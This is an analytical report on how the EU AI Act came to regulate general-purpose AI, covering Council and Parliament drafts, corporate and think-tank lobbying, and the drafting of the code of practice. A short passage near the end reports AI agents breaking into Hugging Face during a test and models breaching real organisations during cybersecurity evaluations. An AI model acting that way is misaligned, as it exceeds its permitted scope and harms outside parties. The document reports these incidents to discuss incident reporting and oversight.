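The Czech presidency kept general-purpose AI in the law but postponed the difficult decisions. For a meeting on 29 September 2022, it revised the main article to "tailor the requirements", according to its covering note (Council of the EU, 2022). Under the position ministers adopted on 6 December, the Commission would use implementing acts, detailed rules that it adopts after a law has passed, to "take stock of and adapt the obligations" of developers (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*).

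The Commission would first have to consult the public and assess the impact. Schyns estimated this would take at least a year and a half, and called the delay a win for the technology industry.

The industry was certainly in a better position after the Council's negotiations than before them, but the Council kept developers of general-purpose AI subject to these requirements, although Google, Microsoft and BSA had wanted them left out. The evidence that companies caused the delay is no better than the evidence that think tanks caused the inclusion. Schyns concedes that the Council's secrecy makes it hard to tell how the lobbying worked. Several governments had already opposed the French text in May, before that autumn's campaign, and a presidency that needs a majority often postpones what its members can't agree on.

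The Future of Life Institute had asked for more, and in August 2022 it repeated its request for duties before and after a system reaches the market (Future of Life Institute, 2022). The institute's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* also lists an October 2022 civil society letter on general-purpose AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, six days before the ministers met. The clause on implementing acts in the Council's position was already in earlier Czech drafts, so it was not a response to the release.

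### Parliament before and after ChatGPT

Members of Parliament had tabled thousands of amendments by June 2022, and the political groups already disagreed about general-purpose AI:

- The Greens and the Left wanted to treat any system with "undetermined or indeterminate" uses as high-risk.
- The centre-right European People's Party proposed a limited assessment that covered risk management, data, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
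- The liberal group, Renew, wanted developers to comply only with the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- The European Conservatives and Reformists wanted general-purpose systems to fall outside the Act unless someone put them to a regulated use.

The conservatives' amendment repeated, almost word for word, a phrase from the Slovenian Article 52a, which the Council had circulated six months earlier. Renew's amendment covered the one article that the Future of Life Institute wanted developers to meet in full, but dropped everything else on the institute's list. To justify it, Renew argued, as the industry did, that each company in the chain should have the right responsibilities.

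In February 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, Schyns still thought that Parliament might follow the Council and leave general-purpose AI for later. A note in the margin of the draft read "GPAI will be treated separately". But the negotiators had begun to discuss treating systems that generate human-like text as high-risk.

In March, the two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that produce complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". Lobbying peaked that month. OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT to members of Parliament and, according to the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, asked for "flexibility". She also met people from Microsoft's ethics team, who preferred voluntary commitments. Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should focus on "the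 risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to meeting minutes found by Corporate Europe Observatory.

Parliament then adopted a tiered system on 14 June 2023. A general-purpose system was not high-risk by default. A new Article 28b required providers of foundation models to deal with "reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy". According to Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, they had to identify and reduce these risks with the help of independent experts. Providers of generative models also had to disclose that their content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

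Parliament's definition of a foundation model largely followed Stanford's. The reference to foreseeable risks resembles the Future of Life Institute's requests of 2021 and 2022, but the concept is common in product safety law, as both the institute and Muller had pointed out. The institute did not get the high-risk classification it had wanted since 2021.

Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the move away from a general high-risk classification to lobbying by large technology companies. The timing fits that explanation, and some of the meetings are on record. But Voss and others on the right had resisted broad duties since the previous year, and the lead negotiators needed a majority. The broad definition could also include simple tools for recognising objects in pictures, which was a practical reason for a narrower category.

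The companies were still dissatisfied. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but later withdrew the threat. Sundar Pichai of Google met Commissioner Thierry Breton to announce a voluntary pact that would apply until the Act took effect.

### The AI Now and Mozilla brief

In 2023, while Parliament was still working on its position, researchers better known for their work on discrimination and corporate power asked for the Act to cover general-purpose AI, much as the AI safety groups did. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation were among those who wrote a brief making the case. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed it, according to the AI Now Institute.

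They wanted rules for every stage of a product's life, including the developer's choice of data and design, because companies further down the chain could not fix those choices. They praised the Council's broad definition and warned against a law written only for chatbots. They also opposed letting developers escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer, which is roughly what the French exception had allowed. Gebru had been working on the subject well before ChatGPT, and Google had dismissed her after she wrote a paper on the harms of large language models.

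The Future of Life Institute agreed on most of these points. Both sides wanted a wide definition and duties for the original developer, and Kak, like the institute, wanted general-purpose models regulated as high-risk. Both also had reservations about Parliament's narrower category. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights complained that Parliament covered these systems only "to a limited extent", less broadly than earlier drafts had. Gstrein and colleagues note that in July 2023 the institute recommended including foundation models and generative AI in the definition of general-purpose AI.

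They differed over why the rules were necessary. The brief cited harms that had already happened and companies that profited from their models while others took the blame. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, the foundation's president, Mark Surman, asked people to focus on regulation instead of "being distracted by hype". *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) opened with warnings from AI pioneers about "the safety threat from advanced AI".

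This difference was much less visible earlier. In its papers of 2021 and 2022, the institute mostly wrote about biased models, small companies and leaks of personal data. One of its main examples, a model with an anti-Muslim bias, could also have come from a digital rights group. Choosing these topics was probably good tactics, because it gave members of Parliament from several parties a reason to agree. But the choice also makes it nearly impossible to tell whether legislators who accepted the rule were worried about extreme risks.

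The two sides also disagreed about testing. The institute believed that an outside assessment before release would guarantee that a model was accurate, robust and secure. The brief described the methods for evaluating these models as unsettled and warned that a narrow test would become a box-ticking exercise. Liang had made a similar point in 2021, but he concluded that regulators should wait, while the brief called for wider consultation, including with civil society, on how to test.

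### Think tanks or ChatGPT?

There is a simple argument that ChatGPT led Parliament to vote for duties on foundation models in June 2023. Legislators had not expected it, and an estimated 100 million people a month were using it by that January. Muller, whose organisation had been working on general-purpose AI for at least a year, wrote in *General Purpose AI* (2023) that it was a contentious issue in the negotiations, and that recent language models, several open letters and an Italian investigation had put it "in an even more critical light".

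The order of events limits what ChatGPT can explain:

| Part of the rules | First appearance | Before ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI named, but excluded | Slovenian text, November 2021 | Yes |
| Duties for developers | French text, May 2022 | Yes |
| High-risk status for systems without a fixed use | Greens' and Left's amendments, by June 2022 | Yes |
| Details left to the Commission | Czech drafts, autumn 2022 | Yes |
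| High-risk status for systems that write complex text | Parliament's negotiators, early 2023 | No |
| Separate duties for foundation models | Parliament's draft, spring 2023 | No |
| Summary of copyrighted training material | Parliament's draft, spring 2023 | No |

France included developers six months before ChatGPT was released, and the industry's campaign of September 2022 also came before the release, so ChatGPT cannot have caused either. The money spent on that campaign suggests that people already took the new articles seriously. Without ChatGPT, the Council's position would probably have been much the same. The Act might then have covered general-purpose AI in principle and left the Commission to decide what that meant.

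The parts that appeared in 2023 are harder to attribute to think tanks. Nobody in the Council had proposed a summary of training material, and the Future of Life Institute's draft articles of May 2022 didn't include one. The focus on systems that write text was also much more likely a response to ChatGPT than to any think tank's paper. But public alarm and advocacy overlapped by then, since the institute had published one of that spring's open letters, which called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

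The institute does well on the first of the four checks because it held its position more than a year before ChatGPT's release. The text moved in its direction, though without the outside assessment it wanted. Its contact with Parliament is on record. There is no record of contact with the French presidency, but Council diplomats don't have to declare such meetings. The evidence doesn't rule out other explanations for the French text, above all ALLAI, which made the same case to the same committees, and the governments that had sent in comments.

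The claim is harder to support for The Future Society. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a report in which The Future Society criticises developers for warning regulators about dangerous models while racing to build more capable ones. This is evidence of the think tank's views, but it does not connect them to any change in the drafts. Most of the think tank's recorded high-level Commission meetings on the Act took place after Parliament had voted.

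The record supports, at most, the conclusion that advocates helped make developers' duties an option under serious consideration before ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's popularity then made the subject hard to postpone. Governments sent comments to the French presidency in early 2022. If any of them asked for developers' duties in words that only the institute or ALLAI had used, the case for that organisation's influence would be much stronger. Freedom of information requests have already produced minutes from the same working group, so a researcher could reasonably request the comments too.

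## National governments and the AI Act negotiations of late 2023

After Parliament's vote in June 2023, national governments still had to agree before developers of foundation models would have duties of their own. In November, three of the largest member states tried to replace the proposed duties with self-regulation.

Parliament, the Council and the Commission held five main rounds of talks from June to December 2023, according to *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University.

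### The talks break down

Spain, which held the Council presidency, sought a compromise. On 17 October it proposed putting unusually capable foundation models in a separate category with stricter duties.

The large American companies disagreed about such tiers. Four days earlier, according to Wang, Microsoft had suggested separating "advanced" foundation models from ordinary ones by a threshold of computing power. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) warned against several tiers with overlapping duties and argued that the proposed thresholds might measure risk poorly in such a young field.

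On 9 November, officials from France, Germany and Italy told a Council working group that they opposed binding rules for foundation models. The next day, Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023). Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* says the talks ended early at the working group meeting on 9 November. That is probably a mix-up of the two meetings, since Parliament does not take part in Council working groups.

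Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, was among those who left. He put the Act's chance of passing at 10% at most that day and at 50% by the following Wednesday, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Parliament's elections were due in June 2024, and Dragoș Tudorache, one of its two lead negotiators, regarded the 6 December trilogue as the deadline for a deal.

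Foundation models were one of three open disputes. The others were police use of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, and the division of enforcement between the EU and national authorities. Tudorache called foundation models the most difficult. He and Zenner said the disputes were linked and negotiators would have to solve them together.

### What the three governments proposed

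France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which reached the press on the weekend of 18 and 19 November. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The compulsory part was a model card, in which the developer describes how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The card could include the number of parameters and the results of bias studies and security tests.

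A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report developers that broke the code. There would be no penalties at first. The EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the problem, but only after an impact assessment.

The governments mainly argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, as Google and Microsoft had argued in 2022. The governments also explicitly rejected a two-tier approach, and therefore Spain's proposal.

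Under the paper's proposal, every developer would have had to publish a model card, so Wang goes a little too far in describing the paper as opposing any compulsory rules. But the duty was weak because it carried no penalty, and the cards would have followed "best practices within the developers community", so developers would largely have chosen what to disclose.

Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called the position a U-turn. France's reversal was the sharpest, since its presidency had written duties for developers into the Council's draft in May 2022.

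### From the joint paper to the December deal

Parliament reacted angrily to the joint paper, which one of its officials called "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv (2023). The Spanish presidency said it appreciated the contribution and would keep working towards an agreement. *AI Act: MPs reject waiver on regulation of foundation models* (Table.Media, 2023) expected binding rules to fall short of a qualified majority among the governments. A blocking minority would still have needed a fourth state.

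The Commission had meanwhile circulated a compromise on 19 November. According to the summary in *EU AI Legislation*, it kept the tiers but applied them to general-purpose AI models. It included transparency duties, plus risk-reduction measures and codes of practice for models with systemic risk. It also distinguished between models and the systems built on them, as the three governments wanted. The two documents came out on the same weekend, so it is hard to say whether either influenced the other.

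Public criticism of the governments continued until the final talks. On 29 November Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, urged them not to give in to the industry's claim that the Act would hold back innovation, ANSA reported in *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). On 5 December *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) criticised the three governments on Verfassungsblog, a website widely read by constitutional lawyers.

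The final trilogue began on 6 December. By early the next morning negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose AI, but the rules on law enforcement then held up the talks, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. The dispute over general-purpose AI had nearly ended the negotiations in November.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final law |
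|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Binding duties | Code of conduct with compulsory model cards | Binding duties, with a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply |
| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk |
| Computing threshold | None | None | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations in training |
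| Main content | Reducing foreseeable risks with independent experts, data quality, documentation | Capabilities, limits, bias studies, security tests | For all: documentation, copyright policy, training summary. With systemic risk: evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |
| Open-source models | No exemption | No provision | Exempt from some duties unless they pose systemic risk |

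Parliament had wanted its risk duties to apply more widely, but the final law imposes them only on developers whose models pose systemic risk. The three governments had mainly opposed a two-tier system and binding duties, and the law includes both.

Wang mistakenly gives the 10²⁵ figure in operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, rather than the total operations used to train a model. According to the thesis, the November compromise set the threshold at 10²⁶ and the negotiators lowered it to 10²⁵ in December. This made the rules stricter, though Wang presents it as a further retreat from strict rules. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have been below the November threshold but is above the final one.

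Corporate Europe Observatory complained in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the threshold. This was a fair criticism of the law's immediate effect, but a fixed threshold covers more models as companies train larger ones.

### How Mistral and Aleph Alpha reached their governments

Mistral AI started in April 2023 and had 22 employees, but within about three months its representatives had met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. In October it also had three meetings with members of the European Parliament, mainly about rules for open-source AI, according to Wang.

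Mistral's most important link to the French government was Cédric O, a former secretary of state for digital affairs. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an article by Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, describes him as someone President Emmanuel Macron listened to. O managed Mistral's EU relations and helped start the open letter that about 150 executives signed after Parliament's vote. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI with representatives of Google and Meta.

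In 2022, while still in government, O had called for more regulation of AI, even if that made European rules differ from American ones. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from holding shares in technology companies. It adds that his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million, and that French senators criticised the conflict of interest.

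Macron also invited Mistral and Dust, another French AI company, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state announce something based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory cites this as evidence that the dinner influenced France's position on the AI Act. But Wang dates the post to 15 June 2023, five months before the joint paper, and the quoted words don't mention the Act. They are good evidence that French start-ups had access to the president, but much weaker evidence of where France's November position came from.

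Aleph Alpha, a company in Heidelberg, had at least as much access in Germany. Between June and November 2023 it met ministers and state secretaries twelve times, according to LobbyControl research cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. Those it met included Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at its retreat in Meseberg.

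Lobbyregister's *Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2023) shows that the company first joined the German lobby register on 17 August, about two months after the first of these meetings. The company may still have followed the rules, because the duty to register depended on how regularly it lobbied. But anyone who relied on the register that summer would have missed the start of the campaign.

Aleph Alpha argued in its lobby papers that the law should regulate the uses of AI models rather than the models themselves. The German government later took this position. In October, after French, German and Italian ministers met technology companies, Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI."

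The German economy ministry also had its own reasons. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's documented meetings began, an internal memo recommended that the ministry raise its profile on AI because the subject was getting wide press coverage. If the minister already wanted to be seen supporting German AI, Aleph Alpha would have had little persuading to do, and perhaps none.

Italy signed the same paper, although Corporate Europe Observatory names no Italian start-up with influence similar to that of the two companies. Euractiv's reporting suggests that France led the opposition and that Germany and Italy then supported it, so Italy may have joined for reasons that had little to do with either company.

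### The companies' own account

In public, Mistral presented the dispute as a question of fair competition. On 16 November Mensch wrote that the planned rules would be extremely harmful to Europe's emerging AI companies. He said he wanted rules that did not give established firms, none of them European, an unfair advantage. That month he also opposed requiring developers to disclose their training data and asked regulators to look only at the most powerful models.

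Four days after the deal, Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed it. The company said recent changes would probably prevent overregulation in some areas, but it called the requirements for general-purpose models demanding and worried that vague legal terms would harm smaller providers. Andrulis later called the Act "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse", according to MLex's *EU's AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral.

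Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably lost on their main demand but escaped the most expensive duties, since the law regulates models but its threshold initially left them in the lighter tier. Critics treat these statements as an admission that the companies won, but a company in that position would also say the same things.

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft.

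The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that several people involved noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing it for them. This overlap in lobbying makes Mistral's case for European independence less convincing. It does not show that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying, and Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules.

### Did small European companies succeed where large American ones failed?

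Wang thinks so. The thesis asks why Parliament withstood heavy lobbying from large American companies until June 2023, while the EU gave way in December after two small European companies had joined in. Wang tests three possible explanations:

- Exclusive access: the small companies could reach their own governments in ways that large foreign ones could not. Wang finds support for this.
- Different arguments or tactics: Wang rejects this, because both sides combined private meetings with public pressure and both warned about European competitiveness.
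- Greater credibility: Wang finds some support for this, since ministers repeated the small companies' arguments and treated them as representatives of European innovation.

The second result is the most convincing. Wang compares the companies' papers and statements and finds that their message was much the same, though the large companies supplied more technical detail. If one side did better, it was probably not because it had better arguments.

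The claim of exclusive access to national governments is harder to defend. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft also met heads of state in Europe. Wang found few records of large American companies lobbying national governments, apart from a lunch that Google offered French legislators and officials in June 2023. But Aleph Alpha's twelve meetings are known because LobbyControl investigated that company, and Wang has no equally thorough count for Google or Microsoft.

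It is also hard to tell from the timing whether the small companies' lobbying weakened the text. They began to lobby in June 2023, just as the decision moved from Parliament alone to negotiations with governments. Those governments had already been more cautious than Parliament, and in December 2022, four months before Mistral existed, they had left the details of developers' duties to the Commission. The text might have become weaker in the trilogues even without Mistral or Aleph Alpha.

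Wang concedes that there is no direct evidence of how credible officials found the companies' information, and suggests interviews to find out. A simpler explanation is that a minister may repeat a domestic company's argument because supporting the company is popular, whether or not the minister believes the argument.

The outcome also fits the thesis less well than Wang suggests. The table lists what companies and governments asked for in the second half of 2023, mostly as Wang reports it.

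| Demand | Who made it | In the final law? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for uses, not for models | Aleph Alpha, Mistral, the three governments | No |
| No separate tier for the most capable models | Google, the three governments | No |
| A computing threshold for stricter duties | Microsoft | Yes |
| No compulsory assessment by outside experts | BSA | Yes |
| No published summary of copyrighted training data | Microsoft, Meta, BSA | No |
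| Lighter rules for open-source models | BSA, German AI Association | Partly |

Microsoft and BSA, which represents mainly large American companies, got two of their demands. The small companies' central demand failed, although Mensch had also asked for attention to the most powerful models and could count the threshold as a partial success. The outcome was not a clear win for small companies over large ones, since both got lighter rules than Parliament wanted and both have to publish a summary of their training material.

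Wang relies on the same research as Corporate Europe Observatory, by LobbyControl and its French counterpart, the Observatoire des Multinationales, so the two accounts don't independently confirm each other. They do establish that two young companies met the most senior politicians in their countries during the months when those countries' positions took shape. These meetings probably made the governments more determined, but the claim that they "tipped the scales", as Corporate Europe Observatory puts it, needs evidence from inside the ministries.

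### What safety organisations did

In Berlin, KIRA took the opposite position to Aleph Alpha. According to its lobby register entry on the AI Act, KIRA argued for including general-purpose AI in the law, with binding duties on transparency and evaluation. It wanted providers to be responsible for meeting these duties, not just the companies that use their models. After the December deal, KIRA asked the German government to approve the text in the Council.

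The final law closely matches these requests, but this is poor evidence that KIRA influenced it. KIRA dates the entry to April 2024, four months after the deal, so it cannot show what KIRA wanted beforehand. The entry also lists no meetings or dates for this work. KIRA's second request, for German approval, came after the text was settled and aimed only to stop Germany from rejecting a compromise it had helped to negotiate.

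In Brussels, The Future Society had three high-level meetings with the Commission that autumn. Two fell between the joint paper and the final trilogue, too late to have produced the two-tier compromise, which the Commission had circulated on 19 November. They could still have helped the Commission defend the compromise or change its details. The October meeting was early enough to have influenced the compromise itself, though Spain was also working on tiers that month.

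Published accounts of lobbying in Paris are mostly about companies. Corporate Europe Observatory mentions no safety organisation with access comparable to Mistral's. France led the opposition to the duties, and if no safety organisation had such access, French officials heard mainly from people who wanted the duties removed.

Researchers, think tanks and civil society organisations signed a public letter supporting the Spanish presidency's approach. They argued that making developers responsible for the risks of foundation models would protect the smaller European companies that build products on them. This argument was a sensible answer to the joint paper because it gave governments an economic reason to accept the duties. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the American researcher Gary Marcus also campaigned to keep foundation models in the law. People also argued in opinion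 articles and on social media, sometimes accusing individual lobbyists of lying.

### Campaigning or inside work?

People who work on AI safety have drawn different lessons from these weeks. Some think the field spends too much on research and too little on communications, and cite the fight over foundation models as a case where well-known people and public pressure were needed. They concede that the effect of any single campaign is hard to know. Others agree that campaigning contributed but doubt that it deserved a larger share of the effort, since policy researchers had worked out the proposed rules and other staff had built contacts in Brussels.

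The timing doesn't clearly support either side. Parliament had voted for binding duties in June, and its negotiators walked out on 10 November, before Amnesty's appeal and the criticism of the joint paper. The Commission's compromise also came before most of the public criticism. Campaigners therefore can't take credit for Parliament's resistance or for the basic design of the deal.

The think tanks might have influenced the governments' decision to accept the two-tier approach. France, Germany and Italy had rejected it by 19 November but agreed to it, at least provisionally, by 7 December. Public criticism may have made it embarrassing to hold out, especially for politicians who had praised the Act as a world first. Private briefings may have reassured officials that the duties were workable.

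The governments may have accepted binding duties on models for at least three other reasons. Parliament could refuse any deal without such duties, and the governments would then have risked losing the whole Act before the elections. The high threshold for the strictest rules would initially exempt Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which removed much of the reason to object. And because the three disputes were linked, Parliament may have given way on police use of biometric identification in return for keeping duties on models.

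The first two probably mattered most, because they explain why the governments moved when they did without requiring anyone to have changed their mind about AI risk. Think tanks may still have contributed to both, by helping Parliament's negotiators hold their position or by making the tiered design look practical. An organisation that supplied a usable definition of the top tier in October could have had more effect than one that gathered a hundred signatures in December.

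The record is not enough to determine how much the think tanks contributed. The crucial documents would be the instructions that Paris, Berlin and Rome sent to their negotiators between 19 November and 7 December. If a ministry changed its instructions after a think tank briefed it, and gave the think tank's reasons, that would be strong evidence that private advocacy worked. If its officials discussed the bad press instead, public campaigning would be the more likely explanation.

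The change in the threshold is the best detail to investigate because it came after the public campaign and The Future Society's November meetings had begun. It cut the amount of training compute that triggers the strictest duties to a tenth of the figure in the November draft. Safety organisations had an obvious interest in a lower threshold, but so did anyone who wanted the top tier to include GPT-4, and Wang does not identify who asked for the change.

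## Shaping the code of practice and technical standards

For the most capable models, the AI Act does not specify whether outsiders must take part in evaluations, which risks companies must look for or how quickly they must report incidents. Codes, guidelines and technical standards settle these details after the law has passed.

Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, a guide for civil society groups and their funders, expect these documents to be crucial for holding anyone to account. They also warn that industry can use them to widen loopholes. For an organisation that lost an argument in Parliament or the Council, every draft is another chance to win it. There are four main ways to take part:

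- Comment on draft guidelines and implementing rules. Anyone can do this while a Commission consultation is open.
- Help to draft a code of practice. Organisations apply to the AI Office for a place.
- Work on technical standards. Experts usually join through the standards body of their own country.
- Sit on the Advisory Forum or the Scientific Panel. The Commission appoints the members of both.

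Even a short consultation can be worth the effort. The Commission took comments on its guidelines about banned AI practices for only four weeks, according to *One year of the AI Act*, a review by the digital rights network EDRi. The final guidelines still closed a loophole that could have let governments invoke national security without credible reasons. EDRi welcomed the change but did not claim that its comments had caused it.

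Serving on expert bodies takes up staff time, so Iwańska and colleagues ask funders to support organisations whose people are appointed to them. They also urge funders and EU institutions to be wary of "longtermist" groups, which they think distract policymakers from harms that AI already causes. AI safety think tanks therefore compete with some digital rights groups for the same seats and grants.

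### Who wrote the code

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code of practice for general-purpose models. They chaired four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, identifying and assessing risks, technical safeguards, and how companies manage risk internally. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and two people from AI safety think tanks, Daniel Privitera of KIRA and Markus Anderljung of GovAI.

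Privitera and Anderljung served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. Even so, few roles could have given them better access to the text. Their role also complicates claims about influence, because a think tank does not need to lobby an expert who already agrees with it.

The AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations to the drafting process, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory researched with LobbyControl. Other accounts give a figure of about 1,000 participants, which is probably a count of people or applicants. The experts published a draft, participants commented in writing and at meetings, and the experts wrote the next draft.

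| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | The Commission appoints the 13 experts |
| November 2024 | First draft |
| December 2024 | Second draft; comments due by 15 January 2025 |
| March 2025 | Third draft, nearly a month late; last comments due at the end of the month |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline in the AI Act, which the experts miss |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code |
| 18 July 2025 | Commission guidelines that clarify definitions |
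| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers start to apply |

Most participants had little chance to argue in meetings. They could not unmute themselves. They typed questions into an online tool beforehand and voted on each other's, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Applications for a speaking slot sometimes closed before the AI Office had circulated the document under discussion.

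Written comments were therefore a small organisation's main tool, followed by allies who would vote for its questions. But the AI Office did not share a full list of participants, so Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find people who might agree with her.

### Outside evaluation of models

Companies objected to a requirement that outsiders assess a model before its release. They called it too burdensome, unfeasible and more than the Act requires, according to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. They also feared that they would, in effect, need a licence to sell the model.

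The second draft accommodated the companies. It included a decision tree that required providers to use outside assessors before release in only a few cases, and an assurance that this was not an approval procedure. CSIS calls this probably the most notable change in industry's favour. AI safety organisations still wanted outside assessment to be compulsory. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, so the companies were not united.

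The final code came closer to what the safety organisations wanted. Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) report in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre paper, that new models with systemic risk must undergo outside evaluation, and that evaluators get free access to the most capable versions. Models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies are exempt. Torchio and Goodgeri think the exemption may matter little, because companies want each release to stand out. That seems optimistic, since a company can easily advertise a model as a great advance and still tell the regulator that it is no more dangerous than the last one.

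The safety organisations pass the first two checks for influence, since they held their position by January 2025 and the text later moved towards it. They could also comment on every draft. But the drafters may have favoured outside evaluation anyway, and companies fought harder against other measures. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

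Dividing the credit among the safety organisations is even harder, because CSIS describes them as a single faction and does not distinguish between SaferAI, GovAI, Pour Demain, The Future Society and the Future of Life Institute. The organisations' dated comments on the second and third drafts would show whether one of them had proposed the exemption or the access rule before the experts wrote it.

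### The list of systemic risks

The first draft named six systemic risks that providers would have to look for. The second draft would have required providers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, but left "additional risks for consideration" in effect optional.

Once there was an optional class of risks, companies could ask for a risk to be moved into it. Google and Microsoft both asked to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination", using identical wording in papers they sent to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that they coordinated, though both may have copied a trade association. The third draft put discrimination in the optional class, so providers had to check for it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

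Torchio and Goodgeri's account suggests that assessing the risk of discrimination was already optional in the second draft. Corporate Europe Observatory's account is more convincing because it quotes the companies asking for this change, which they would have had no reason to do if the experts had already made it.

Eight current and former members of the European Parliament told Commissioner Henna Virkkunen of their "great concern" about the third draft. Civil society organisations protested to her that measures against fundamental rights abuses, child sexual abuse material and privacy violations were voluntary. The final code dropped the two classes of risk and requires providers to examine whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, are systemic.

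Torchio and Goodgeri welcome this as the end of the hierarchy, but part of it remains. An appendix still lists four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Torchio and Goodgeri want the AI Office to add discrimination to the appendix at the next review.

AI safety groups did better out of the list than digital rights groups. Loss of human control stayed compulsory, while discrimination, the subject of the documented lobbying, did not. The Act's preamble mentions both dangers, so its wording alone doesn't explain why the experts treated them differently. They may have thought that discrimination depends more on how a customer uses a model, as the companies had long argued. The outcome probably did little to reassure digital rights groups that a focus on extreme risks leaves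 room for their concerns.

### Incident reporting

Companies worried that reporting an incident would expose them to lawsuits and bad publicity. The second draft therefore stated that a report to the AI Office was not an admission of wrongdoing. This was a small concession and probably useful for safety too, since companies that fear the consequences of reporting have a reason to define incidents narrowly.

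The final code sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Its weak point is the period before release, because regulators receive the full report on a model only when the company puts it on the market. By then it may be too late to deal with a dangerous capability. The experts also removed whistleblower protection from the final text.

Torchio and Goodgeri want companies to share interim reports before release and the whistleblower protection to be restored. They thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions, so the two organisations probably wanted similar changes.

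Ten months after the paper came out, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations in cybersecurity evaluations. Torchio and Goodgeri had asked for more oversight of the testing phase. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face case under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, but the Commission learnt of some cases from the press. A reporting deadline is of little use if the company decides that an event does not need to be reported.

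### Two opposite complaints about access

In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". CSIS's estimate that industry made up about 20% of the participants supports this, since the developers were only part of that share. CSIS also warned that a code written against the industry would have no legitimacy.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had better access to the drafting process than civil society did. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, to which the AI Office reportedly invited some thirty companies, 15 of them American. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to participants, did not receive the minutes the AI Office had promised. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when the AI Office told them that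 only minor changes were still possible.

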